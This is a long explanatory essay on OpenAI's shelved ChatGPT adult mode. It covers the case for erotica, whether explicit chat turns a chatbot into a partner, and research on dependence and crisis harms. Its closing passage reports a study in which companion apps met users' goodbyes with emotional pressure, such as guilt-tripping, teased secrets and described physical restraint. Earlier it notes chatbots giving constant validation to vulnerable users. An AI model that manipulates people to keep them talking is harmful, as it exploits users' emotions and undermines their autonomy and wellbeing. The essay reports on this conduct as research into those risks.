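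It isn't clear how long the limit to text would have lasted. Weatherbed described it as the plan "at launch", and Jang had suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might extend the same freedom to images and videos if they were neither abusive nor illegal. This makes Android Authority's talk of a "first step" a little more plausible. The week before the Journal's report, Musk had said that Grok's image and video generator could produce whatever is "allowed in an R-rated movie". Altman had also compared his policy to R-rated films, so the comparison is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will stop at text.

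### The case for allowing it

Romance novelists had the most practical reason to want adult mode. Much of their work includes sex scenes, and a writing assistant that refuses to draft or edit them is of limited use. The site AI Apps for Authors (2026) pointed out that text with no images, voice or video is what romance and erotica authors "work with every single day". The text-only limit therefore made the feature safer without making it less useful to them. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* had joked in 2024 that aspiring romance novelists should start saving for a subscription.

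Other users felt that OpenAI had already promised them this freedom. Futurism's *Delayed Climax* quoted a complaint that ChatGPT still stopped short of explicit scenes and had started using metaphor instead. These users pointed to a line in the Model Spec that prohibited only sexual content involving minors. They overlooked a separate rule in the same document that still barred most erotica, though publishing both rules was likely to confuse some people.

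Many supporters also believe that sexual content isn't harmful in itself. If they're right, a company needs a better reason than embarrassment to ban it. Paasonen's interviewees described sexual self-expression as important to their wellbeing. Brown argued that regulators should let many kinds of AI tools develop so that people could choose the ones that matched their values. She expected a moral panic to hurt sex workers most, since some performers were already making their own chatbots. Her argument is strongest for invented characters and willing adults. It doesn't address the harm to a woman whose photograph someone else has altered, because she can't protect herself by choosing a different chatbot.

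A more cautious defence is that people will get AI pornography somewhere. Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, saw serious risks in OpenAI's idea, but told NPR that it was better for the company to offer legal porn "with safety in mind" than for people to turn to open-source models without safeguards. The argument depends on how many people would use OpenAI's product instead of those models. Some would probably use both, and others might try AI erotica only because it appeared in an app they already had.

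Supporters can also point to history, since pornographers have often been early users of new technology. Dipping Into Light's *Clarissa Smith on the Intersection of Human Sexuality and Pornography* describes people trading pornography over Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, when the web was still slow and mostly text. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*, published soon after OpenAI shelved its plan, reports that adult companies were among the first to take electronic payments and that adult performers sold subscriptions well before the big streaming services did. "You can almost say that they invented e-commerce," said Frederick Lane, who has written a book on the business. Demand for pictures and then video required ever faster connections, and other firms hired programmers who had learned to build fast websites in the adult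 industry.

Axios also repeated the familiar story that VHS beat Betamax in the home-video market partly because Sony restricted adult content on Betamax. This is harder to be sure of, because VHS tapes also recorded for longer and more manufacturers made VHS machines. The history also suffers from selection bias, because people remember the technologies that succeeded after pornographers adopted them and forget the ones that failed.

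Even if pornography did help new technologies find their first customers, that history has little bearing on ChatGPT, which had long since found its own without it. The history is more useful as a reason for caution about the word "pornification", because video recorders and online payments were both closely linked to pornography early on, yet most people went on to use them for films and shopping.

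Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that she expected the large AI companies to stay out of the market and smaller, more entrepreneurial ones to fill it with something like an AI version of the subscription site OnlyFans. If she is right, most AI erotica will come from companies whose business model is sexual content.

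## Whether explicit language would make ChatGPT a partner

Android Authority's other complaint was that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be "more than just friends" with its users. This complaint is about the relationship between the user and the chatbot, so it doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT's sex scenes count as pornography. One way to test it is to ask what people with chatbot partners get from them and how much of that the Naughty chats setting would have added.

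### What makes a chatbot work as a partner

Studies of people with AI partners suggest that five features do most of the work:

- a stable persona, with a name and manner that stay much the same from day to day,
- memory of earlier conversations,
- expressions of affection,
- initiative, meaning that the chatbot sometimes moves the relationship along without waiting for the user,
- permission to talk about sex.

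People can do without some of these. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in such relationships for *Large Language Lovers*, and one described the companion as simply Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with no invented character.

Users seem to put the most effort into maintaining a companion's persona and memory. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied kept "memory documents" in Google Docs, recording milestones and facts about the companion so that they could restore it if the chatbot lost context. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who advised others to save a description of their companion's style, its "voice DNA", and reuse it whenever the chatbot drifted. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* describes people buying premium memberships for much the same purpose.

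A chatbot can express affection without mentioning sex. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarises research in which people felt closer to chatbots that replied warmly, mainly because they felt understood. OpenAI also controls affection and sex separately, at least for teenagers. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the teen version of ChatGPT launched in August 2026 restricts explicit content and, under a different rule, may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. This version came six months after the strings, so it doesn't show how OpenAI had designed adult mode, but it does show that the company could change either affection or explicit content without changing the other.

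A relationship can begin when the chatbot takes the initiative. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study said that their chatbot had suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", and they dated the romance from that moment. Other chatbots proposed rituals or seemed reluctant to end a conversation. By contrast, users had to ask for naughty chats.

The strings therefore cover only the last item on the list, and contain nothing about a character, memory, affection or the chatbot making the first move. But ChatGPT already had a memory and accepted custom instructions, which are standing directions for its behavior, and users had found that it could sound affectionate. The setting would have added a missing piece for someone who had already built a partner from these, but would only have added explicit language for someone who used ChatGPT for tax questions.

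Psychologists also describe attachment without reference to sex. Harvard's D3 research institute lists four signs from attachment theory, none of which requires explicit language: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to get on with life. The researcher Julian De Freitas argues that people with AI companions show all four. Some of the evidence for this is thin, including a study of 14 Replika users who worked the app into their lunch breaks and bedtimes.

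### The case for the companion reading

Altman supplied the best evidence for the companion reading. In the October 2025 post where he promised erotica, he also promised a ChatGPT that could "act like a friend", with a personality closer to GPT-4o's, and many people were already using GPT-4o as a partner. An adult who wanted both could have had a warm, humanlike chatbot that also talked about sex. Critics who put the two promises together made a reasonable prediction about how people would use ChatGPT, even if the setting itself affected only language.

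Altman's word "erotica" also left open who would be in the scene. It suggests something a person reads, but 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* took it to mean sex with the chatbot and told readers that they could soon "fuck the bot". The phrase "adult-themed language" in the strings could cover ChatGPT writing a story about two strangers or speaking as the user's lover. The second is much closer to companionship.

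The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2 April 2026) made the most ambitious version of the argument. It held that adult mode "was never really about erotica" and that OpenAI was building "a version of ChatGPT that feels like a relationship". It relied mainly on OpenAI's explanation for delaying adult mode in March, which was that the company wanted to work first on intelligence, personality and making ChatGPT more proactive. "Nobody seemed to notice what the word 'proactive' implied," the article said.

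The clue is weaker than The Next Web made it sound. "Proactive" could describe a chatbot that texts to say it misses you or one that reminds you about a flight. And if OpenAI could work on personality and initiative while it postponed erotica, it didn't need adult mode to build a chatbot that feels like a relationship. At most, OpenAI's explanation for the delay shows that it was interested in some companion-like features, which the critics could have argued without the strings.

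The Next Web also wrote that OpenAI was "about to release" the product, a week after the company had put it on indefinite hold.

The Next Web listed cases of people who came to harm after intense relationships with chatbots, but acknowledged that "None of these cases involved erotica." It argued that erotica would intensify the same attachment because the chatbot would respond to each user personally, escalate when the user did and never refuse, whereas a human partner sometimes must. That is plausible, but the article cited no study comparing attachment with and without sexual content.

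The closest thing to a test in The Next Web's article is the case of Replika, whose maker removed the app's romantic features in 2023. Some users described the change as a bereavement, so romantic features can matter a great deal to people who already have a companion. But Replika had already given those users a persona and a continuing relationship, so their grief can't show that explicit language would create such a bond in an app that offered neither.

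TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* made a more modest argument and did not allege a hidden plan. It argued that people can no longer easily call a chatbot a neutral tool once it can sustain flirtation "or even simply emotionally loaded companionship". This is hard to dispute, but the word "even" shows that the argument depends little on sex. By TechRadar's standard, ChatGPT had already stopped being a neutral tool for everyone who confided in it. TechRadar likewise concluded that OpenAI could not solve the problem "with a settings toggle".

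OpenAI apparently saw some connection too. Android Authority reported that when the company shelved adult mode, it said it wanted to study the effects of both sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding what to do. This supports the companion reading better than anything in the app, but it isn't an admission that explicit chats lead to attachment. A company might study both only because it expected the same people to do both.

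### People who already had a ChatGPT partner

ChatGPT was the most popular choice in the largest online community for people with chatbot partners, even while OpenAI restricted explicit language. This suggests that explicit language is not what turns a chatbot into a partner.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied that community, the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which then had more than 27,000 members, some of whom wore wedding rings for their companions. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, used software to group them by topic, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to label each one on 19 questions. Of these posts, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika.

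About a sixth of posts explained how the relationship had started. More described an accidental beginning (10.2% of all posts) than a deliberate one (6.5%), and the most common accidental route was using the chatbot for a practical task. The chatbot mainly met a need for romantic companionship in 23.3% of posts and for sexual or intimate connection in 3.2%. When members discussed features, they mentioned personality settings (15.1%) and memory (13.1%) more often than sexual content (5.3%).

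These figures fit the idea that persona and memory matter more than permission to be explicit, but they probably understate the interest in sex. People who wanted explicit chats had good reason to use another chatbot, and Replika users have their own forum. Members may also have found it easier to write publicly about love than about sex. A few clearly wanted more than ChatGPT allowed. One complained that it "pretty much won't go any further than a kiss", and 8.1% of posts mentioned censorship.

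The labels are also fairly rough. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.52 on questions that had a single answer. The top-ranked posts of a supportive forum also can't represent everyone with an AI partner. Small differences between percentages therefore mean little here, but the gap between 36.7% and 1.6% is too large to dismiss as labelling error.

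Lee and colleagues studied the same forum later in 2025, when it had passed 75,000 members. They analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed people who had been close to a chatbot for at least two months, and interviewed 13 people for 60 to 80 minutes each. The survey drew 502 responses, but only 43 remained after they removed spam and low-quality answers. Eleven of the interviewees were women, and their relationships had lasted 9.9 months on average.

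None of the 13 set out to find romance. Three began with practical tasks such as job applications and four with writing or role-play. In the survey, people said improvements such as a larger memory had deepened the relationship. Some moved their companions to other chatbots when ChatGPT's safety rules got in the way, and a few praised Grok for having fewer rules, though they often disliked its "frat-boy" manner. For these people, an adult setting might well have been a reason to stay with ChatGPT.

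The pattern also occurs with Claude. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts who first used AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude named Theodore declared their love for each other.

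An assistant can also become something like a companion without anyone declaring it one. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compared heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika through a survey and interviews. The ChatGPT users were more cautious about AI, as one might expect of people who had chosen a general-purpose product, but the researchers still used the same model of companionship to describe both groups' relationships.

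### The loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice withdrawn GPT-4o, the model that many of these users loved. The company replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with little warning, and restored it after protests. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT along with several other models.

Lee and colleagues found that the forum's tone had been growing slightly more positive before the first removal, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and grew slightly more negative afterwards. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of what they analysed. Interviewees missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. A member quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues had applied for a 13-hour work shift "just to earn the money and get my baby back". Some people did prefer GPT-5, including one who thought it had stopped flattering everyone.

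For *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, Jones (2026) spoke to people with AI companions before the second removal. Four told her that some users were mourning. One of her subjects, a single mother called Abbey, had considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion, Lucian, for a year. With help from a human therapist, she was cutting her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. Another, Chris Smith, had spent the previous Valentine's Day showing his companion Sol the moon through a telescope, but was spending this one with his girlfriend.

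People who grieved for GPT-4o mostly described losing a personality. Sex may have been part of the loss for some, since the complaint about kissing came from a user who thought ChatGPT had become stricter after GPT-4o's return. But these attachments formed while OpenAI's published rules barred erotica, so a new setting can't have caused them.

OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, its most companion-like model, 13 days before Android Authority reported the strings, which suggests that it wasn't set on making ChatGPT a partner. Jones, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that one reason was that OpenAI had found it hard to limit the model's potential harms. But OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's "warmth" into its newer models, so it hadn't given up on a friendly chatbot. It seems to have wanted to keep the warmth while reducing users' attachment, which may not be possible.

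### How many people have an AI partner

Nobody quoted in this debate had a good count of how many people date chatbots. The larger figures usually measure something else. For example, Tait cites a January 2026 report by the software company Norton, in which 67% of online daters said they were open to dating a chatbot. Being open to it is very different from doing it, and online daters don't represent the general public.

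Other surveys measure emotional use. In Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, cites a British government institute's finding that 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for emotional purposes every day. That would be two to three million people, but the figure includes people who regularly complain to ChatGPT about work.

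Silicon Canals reports on a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. At least a third showed one or more behaviours that the researchers connected with attachment, though these included using polite social language, which many people do out of habit. More strikingly, about 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. The strongest predictor of attachment was how much emotional support people felt they received. These findings don't show how many respondents considered a chatbot their romantic partner, or whether sex had anything to do with it.

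### Sexual stories without a partner

Sex with a chatbot can also happen without much of a relationship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, sex was the main need in only 3.2% of posts. The figures come from very different samples and measure different things, but they suggest that many people who wanted sexual text from ChatGPT did not fall in love with it.

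Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, looked at this more closely on Character.AI. They gathered user-written descriptions of more than 5.7 million characters, then analysed 1,468 of the most popular and a random 1,000. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by the site's users. They found two main uses. In intimate role-play, the user wants a relationship with the character, such as a boyfriend or an enemy who becomes a lover. In narrative exploration, the user wants a plot or a fictional world, and the chatbot is closer to a co-author.

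The descriptions set up an intimate relationship for 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random sample. Many of the popular characters' descriptions read like the premise of a romance novel. About a quarter gave one side power over the other, as with a boss and an assistant, and 8% involved the mafia or other organised crime. One character, "Mafia Boss Fling", had drawn almost 134 million interactions. Kieserman and colleagues concluded that the most popular characters offer situations "far narrower in scope" than the lasting partnership people usually imagine when they talk about AI companions.

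However, their study only partly separates sexual fiction from attachment. It distinguishes role-play from story-making but allows the two to overlap, and its "intimate" category combines romantic, sexual and emotional connection, covering both secret crushes and husbands. The researchers also read descriptions of characters instead of conversations, so they could see what the creators intended but not how people used the characters, such as whether someone talked to the mafia boss for ten minutes or every night for a year.

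Both kinds of user appear in the Reddit posts. Some wanted to feel loved, which they never had, and one worried about never finding a human partner as good as the chatbot. Others wanted help with writer's block, or a longer life for characters from a favourite show. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. Among the latter, one user wanted a character to fall in love slowly and was annoyed when she proposed after a single compliment, while people playing out a family story didn't want romance at all.

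A setting like Naughty chats could have served the writers and the role-players equally well. The strings don't show which group OpenAI had in mind, and the company might not have known which would use it more.

Devlin told Byline Times that people have long responded socially to technology while suspending their disbelief, much as fans write new stories about characters they love or develop crushes on celebrities. She thinks chatbots are new because they talk back, and today's can do so convincingly for much longer than older ones could. She has also started to hear people say "I know it's not real, but my one is real", which she had never heard before. The Reddit figures fit her account reasonably well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed 42.2% of posts as showing a strong suspension of disbelief and only 1.3% as treating the companion as fully human, although the forum bans discussion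 of whether AI is conscious, which may have kept some believers quiet.

The researcher Julie Carpenter describes her article in the journal *AI & Society* as being about how attachment to conversational AI "develops through interaction over time", with consequences for trust, dependency and governance. This is compatible with Devlin's view, since a person can know that a chatbot is software and still grow attached to it over months of conversation. But it raises a different worry about adult mode. If attachment builds up through repeated contact, knowing that the chatbot isn't real offers limited protection, and the effect of explicit language would depend largely on whether it brought users back to the same character repeatedly. OpenAI would have needed to follow users for months after a launch to find out whether it did.

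## The feared harms to adult users and the evidence for them

Advisers on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI objected to adult mode about a month before the Naughty chats strings came to light. The eight-member council's role was to advise the company and "help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like", according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025, hours before Altman promised erotica.

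In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on its plans for an erotic mode, and every member objected. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in March, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget summarised its report. The members warned that AI-generated erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it meant to go ahead.

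The Decoder describes the objection once as a vote and once as pushback, so the members may not have voted formally. Their unanimity still carries some weight, because OpenAI had picked them and could hardly dismiss them as enemies of the company. But their objection was a professional judgement about a product that nobody had used yet, and the published accounts cite no study of erotica to support that judgement.

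OpenAI employees had concerns of their own, which the Journal also reported. Together, the council and the staff feared five kinds of harm to adults:

- **Emotional dependence:** the user comes to need the chatbot for comfort and feels distressed without it.
- **Compulsive use:** the user keeps going back despite wanting to stop, or despite the cost to sleep or work.
- **Escalation:** the user wants more and more extreme content, and the chatbot supplies it.
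- **Displacement:** time with the chatbot replaces time with friends, family or a partner.
- **Danger in a crisis:** a suicidal or delusional user gets encouragement when they need help.

Each of these harms can happen without the others. Someone might use a sex chatbot compulsively without becoming attached to it, or love a chatbot and still see friends as often as before. A person in crisis could be harmed in a single conversation. Evidence of one harm is therefore weak evidence of another, though people arguing about adult mode often treated them as a single problem.

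### Trials that assigned people to a chatbot

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether chatbots cause harm, because it prevents lonely people from choosing the chatbot group themselves. Researchers have run several randomized trials of chatbot companionship, but none of those described here tested erotica.

The most reassuring result comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. More vulnerable participants, such as those with mental health problems or low self-esteem, did not report bigger effects than the rest.

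The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and again after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. This is hard to interpret, because talking to a chatbot may have made people keener to see their friends or left them feeling that something was missing.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using what they were assigned. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 40 (62%) had kept playing the word games and 14 (22%) had kept talking to Replika, six of them on a continuing basis. Replika was evidently less habit-forming than Wordle, though Wordle is itself very habit-forming. The participants also came from a paid research panel and had not sought out a companion, and with 155 of them the trial could easily have missed a modest effect or a serious one that affects few users.

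*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI helped to run. The researchers had 981 people use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and showed more signs of problematic use. Critics of AI companions tend to quote this finding, but the trial did not assign the amount of time, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. Guingrich and Graziano pointed out that the associations were also small. Most participants started with very little dependence, averaging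 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

In the comparisons that Fang and colleagues randomised, people who had personal conversations finished slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who typed became a little more dependent than people who spoke, after adjusting for time spent. OpenAI planned to limit adult mode to text, which was sensible for other reasons but may not have been the safest choice for limiting dependence.

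According to a New York Times investigation, carried by the MIT Media Lab as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at OpenAI thought the trial was too small and not rigorous enough. The trial had given safety researchers the idea of reminding users to take a break during very long sessions, but OpenAI didn't act on it until months later. The doubts about rigour were partly fair, at least for the finding on heavy users, but they were a poor reason to hold back the reminders, which would have inconvenienced users very little if the finding turned out to be wrong.

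*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial for adult mode. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied how hard a chatbot tries to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour. Adding it to Meta's Llama 3.1 made the chatbot warmer, funnier and readier to talk about "its" feelings, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The 2,028 participants, adults representative of the UK population, each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics.

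At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but the gap in attachment had grown. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their interest in having an AI companion in future was also about 6 points higher. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

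To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers sorted participants into four profiles by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When they compared warm emotional conversations with cold political ones, the increase was one in every 11, or about 9 points.

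These numbers are less clinical than they sound. The study sorted every participant into one of the four profiles, so the dependency group probably includes people whose feelings changed only slightly, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough to make even a small average effect unlikely. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up in marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, apparently because the political conversations helped somewhat and the emotional ones didn't.

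In the trial, appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. This is a reason to doubt that erotica would increase attachment in the way that added warmth might be expected to. Explicit language might have strengthened attachment in some users and embarrassed others.

Some trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app built to support students' wellbeing, and reports preliminary evidence that it worked. Of the students who described using it, 58% mentioned better overall wellbeing. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief came from feeling heard, and it did not build up from day to day. In another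 study he cites, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, though the human pairs had met briefly first.

The trials lasted only three or four weeks, which is short for a relationship but may be less of a limitation than it seems. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li et al., 2025) found that by the third weekly chat, companion users were coming to see a plain research chatbot much as they saw their own companion. The bigger weakness is that most people in the trials hadn't asked for a chatbot, while adult mode would have attracted people who wanted one.

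### People who chose a companion

Studies of existing users cover the right people, but it is hard to separate the chatbot's effects from what was already happening in those people's lives.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, came closest to separating the two. They collected posts by 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each user first joined a Replika forum. They compared the change with that of similar Reddit users who discussed ChatGPT-style chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. After joining, Replika users wrote more about other people, but also used more language associated with grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 companion users described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, along with over-reliance and withdrawal.

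This design rules out some explanations, such as a general rise in gloomy posts on Reddit, but not the possibility that people turned to Replika because a relationship had just ended. People may also have started using the app well before they first posted in a Replika forum. The posts that identified these users begin in January 2023, shortly before Replika's maker removed its erotic features, so some of the grief may have come from losing the companion rather than having one.

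On displacement, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This doesn't prove causation, since people losing touch with friends for other reasons might feel worse and also talk to a chatbot more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar pattern, in which lonely people turned to a companion and continued use deepened their isolation. If that is right, the short-term relief in the experiments and a longer-term decline could both be real.

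In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They grouped the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, failed attempts to quit and disruption to the rest of life.

Posts about romantic partners often showed people using the chatbot to manage their mood (38%) and sometimes showed strong attachment (15%). But disruption to relationships and personal goals appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). Agarwal and colleagues inferred these patterns from what people chose to write, so the figures show an association, not a diagnosis. Still, they fit poorly with the view that romance is what makes a chatbot dangerous. A user who asks an AI coach to approve every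 decision may be in more trouble than one who flirts with a chatbot.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 transcripts that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy, and they do not count affection or attachment alone as harmful. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but visible harm in only 12 (10.5%). Even in the affected conversations the behaviour came and went, and across the whole set it appeared in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages.

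The gap between 63% and 10% suggests that a company that treated every sign of reliance as an emergency would mostly interrupt people who were fine. But a transcript can't show whether someone stopped seeing their friends, so the lower figure probably misses some harm. People who donate their chats may also differ from people who prefer to keep them private, and users of erotica seem especially likely to prefer privacy.

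### Evidence about sexual content itself

Direct evidence about sexual chatbots is thin, and most of it concerns compulsive use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots, some of whom described being hooked on sexual content. These users liked getting exactly the scene they wanted, including niche material they feared others would find unacceptable. The researchers concluded that sexual use can be compulsive but did not class it as a separate type of addiction, because it appeared across the types they had found, such as escapist role-play and reliance on a pseudo-friend. The posts can't show how common the problem is, because they came from people who already thought they had it.

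Requests for niche content don't establish escalation either, because the person asking may have had the same taste for years. To show escalation, researchers would have to follow the same users' requests over time and see whether they became more extreme, preferably comparing them with users of ordinary written erotica. None of the studies here did that, so the staff's fear about extreme content remains plausible but untested.

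Forum studies are also a poor guide to how often people use chatbots for sex. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), sexual role-play was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with AI. But each post could have only one main topic, so the figure leaves out posts that mentioned sex only in passing.

Replika unintentionally created the closest thing to an experiment on erotica when it removed erotic role-play. De Freitas reports that he and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after that change, and from before and after OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. Both changes upset people, but Replika users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. The researchers also asked active Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. The users ranked their companion above every other technology and below only a pet.

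The removal suggests that if OpenAI had launched adult mode and then found it harmful, withdrawing it could have hurt the most dependent users again. The council's critics and supporters both tended to overlook this risk. However, the removal can't show what introducing erotica would do.

| Source | Method | Was erotica tested? | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Random assignment to Replika or word games | No | Yes, for average effects over three weeks |
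| Fang and colleagues | Random assignment to text or voice and to topics | No | Yes for text, voice and topic; no for heavy use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Random assignment to warmer or colder chatbots | No | Yes, but only compared with a colder chatbot |
| Yuan and colleagues | Matched Reddit users, before and after | Not separately | Partly |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Roles and addiction signs inferred from Reddit posts | Romance, but not erotica separately | No |
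| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated transcripts | No; pure role-play left out | No |
| *The AI Genie Phenomenon* | Posts by self-described addicts | Yes | No |
| De Freitas, on Replika | Posts before and after a removal | Yes, its removal | Partly, for removal only |

### Users in crisis

The "sexy suicide coach" warning is based on real deaths, though none is known to have involved erotica from ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* cites a New York Times count of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Altman said that serious problems could affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the newspaper that this might understate the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up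 5% to 15% of the population, seemed most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation.

A newspaper can't find every case, and among hundreds of millions of users some would have had a crisis anyway. The count therefore can't establish how often these crises happen or what caused each one. It does show that the kind of harm the council member described had already occurred without erotica.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two weeks after Altman's promise, reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut poor responses in such conversations by 65–80%. The MIT lab that had worked on the ChatGPT trial also found that the newer model did much better in simulated crises. These improvements are substantial, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many poor responses remained, and conversations about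 distress differ from sex scenes in which distress comes up.

Role-play makes distress harder to recognise. If a user writes that they can't live without their lover, the line might be a cry for help or ordinary romantic dialogue. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of story-based role-play because a character's words need not reflect the user's state of mind. ChatGPT, however, would have had to respond to such conversations. The council's phrase was lurid, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Advisers Alarmed as ChatGPT May Soon Let Users Have Erotic Conversations* fairly calls it a shorthand for a fear, but the difficulty of recognising distress in role-play clearly explains how part of the feared harm could occur.

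Companion apps may also help some users. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves, though nobody can check what would have happened without it. But he also cites audits in which companion apps often responded badly to depression and talk of self-harm.

### Treating adults like adults

Altman defended adult mode mainly by arguing that adults should decide for themselves. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he wrote that giving people "a lot of freedom" in how they use AI was an important part of OpenAI's mission. He made exceptions for content that harms others and for users in a mental health crisis, and said the company would help people reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". OpenAI kept to this position after the council's warning, telling the Journal in March that it still believed in "the principle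 of treating adults like adults", according to Tangermann.

The principle applies strongly here, because someone who had proved their age, switched on a setting and then asked for a sex scene would have agreed to it several times. Adults can buy erotic novels without showing that the books are good for them, and many would have used adult mode with no ill effects. A warmer chatbot made no net difference to the dependency profile of 22 in every 23 people, based on figures from Kirk and colleagues. A supporter could reasonably ask why those 22 should lose something they enjoy.

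Critics usually reply that consent doesn't settle the matter when a company has built the product to hold people's attention, because a user who agrees to explicit language has not agreed to everything the chatbot might do to keep them talking. A novel's text stays the same, but a chatbot, IBTimes UK writes, "adapts, responds, and can mirror emotional cues in real time".

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, supplied the strongest evidence for this reply. In 1,200 conversations, they had GPT-4o play a human user who chatted briefly with a popular companion app and then said goodbye. The companion responded with emotional pressure in 37% of cases. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret worth staying for, and some described physically holding the user back.

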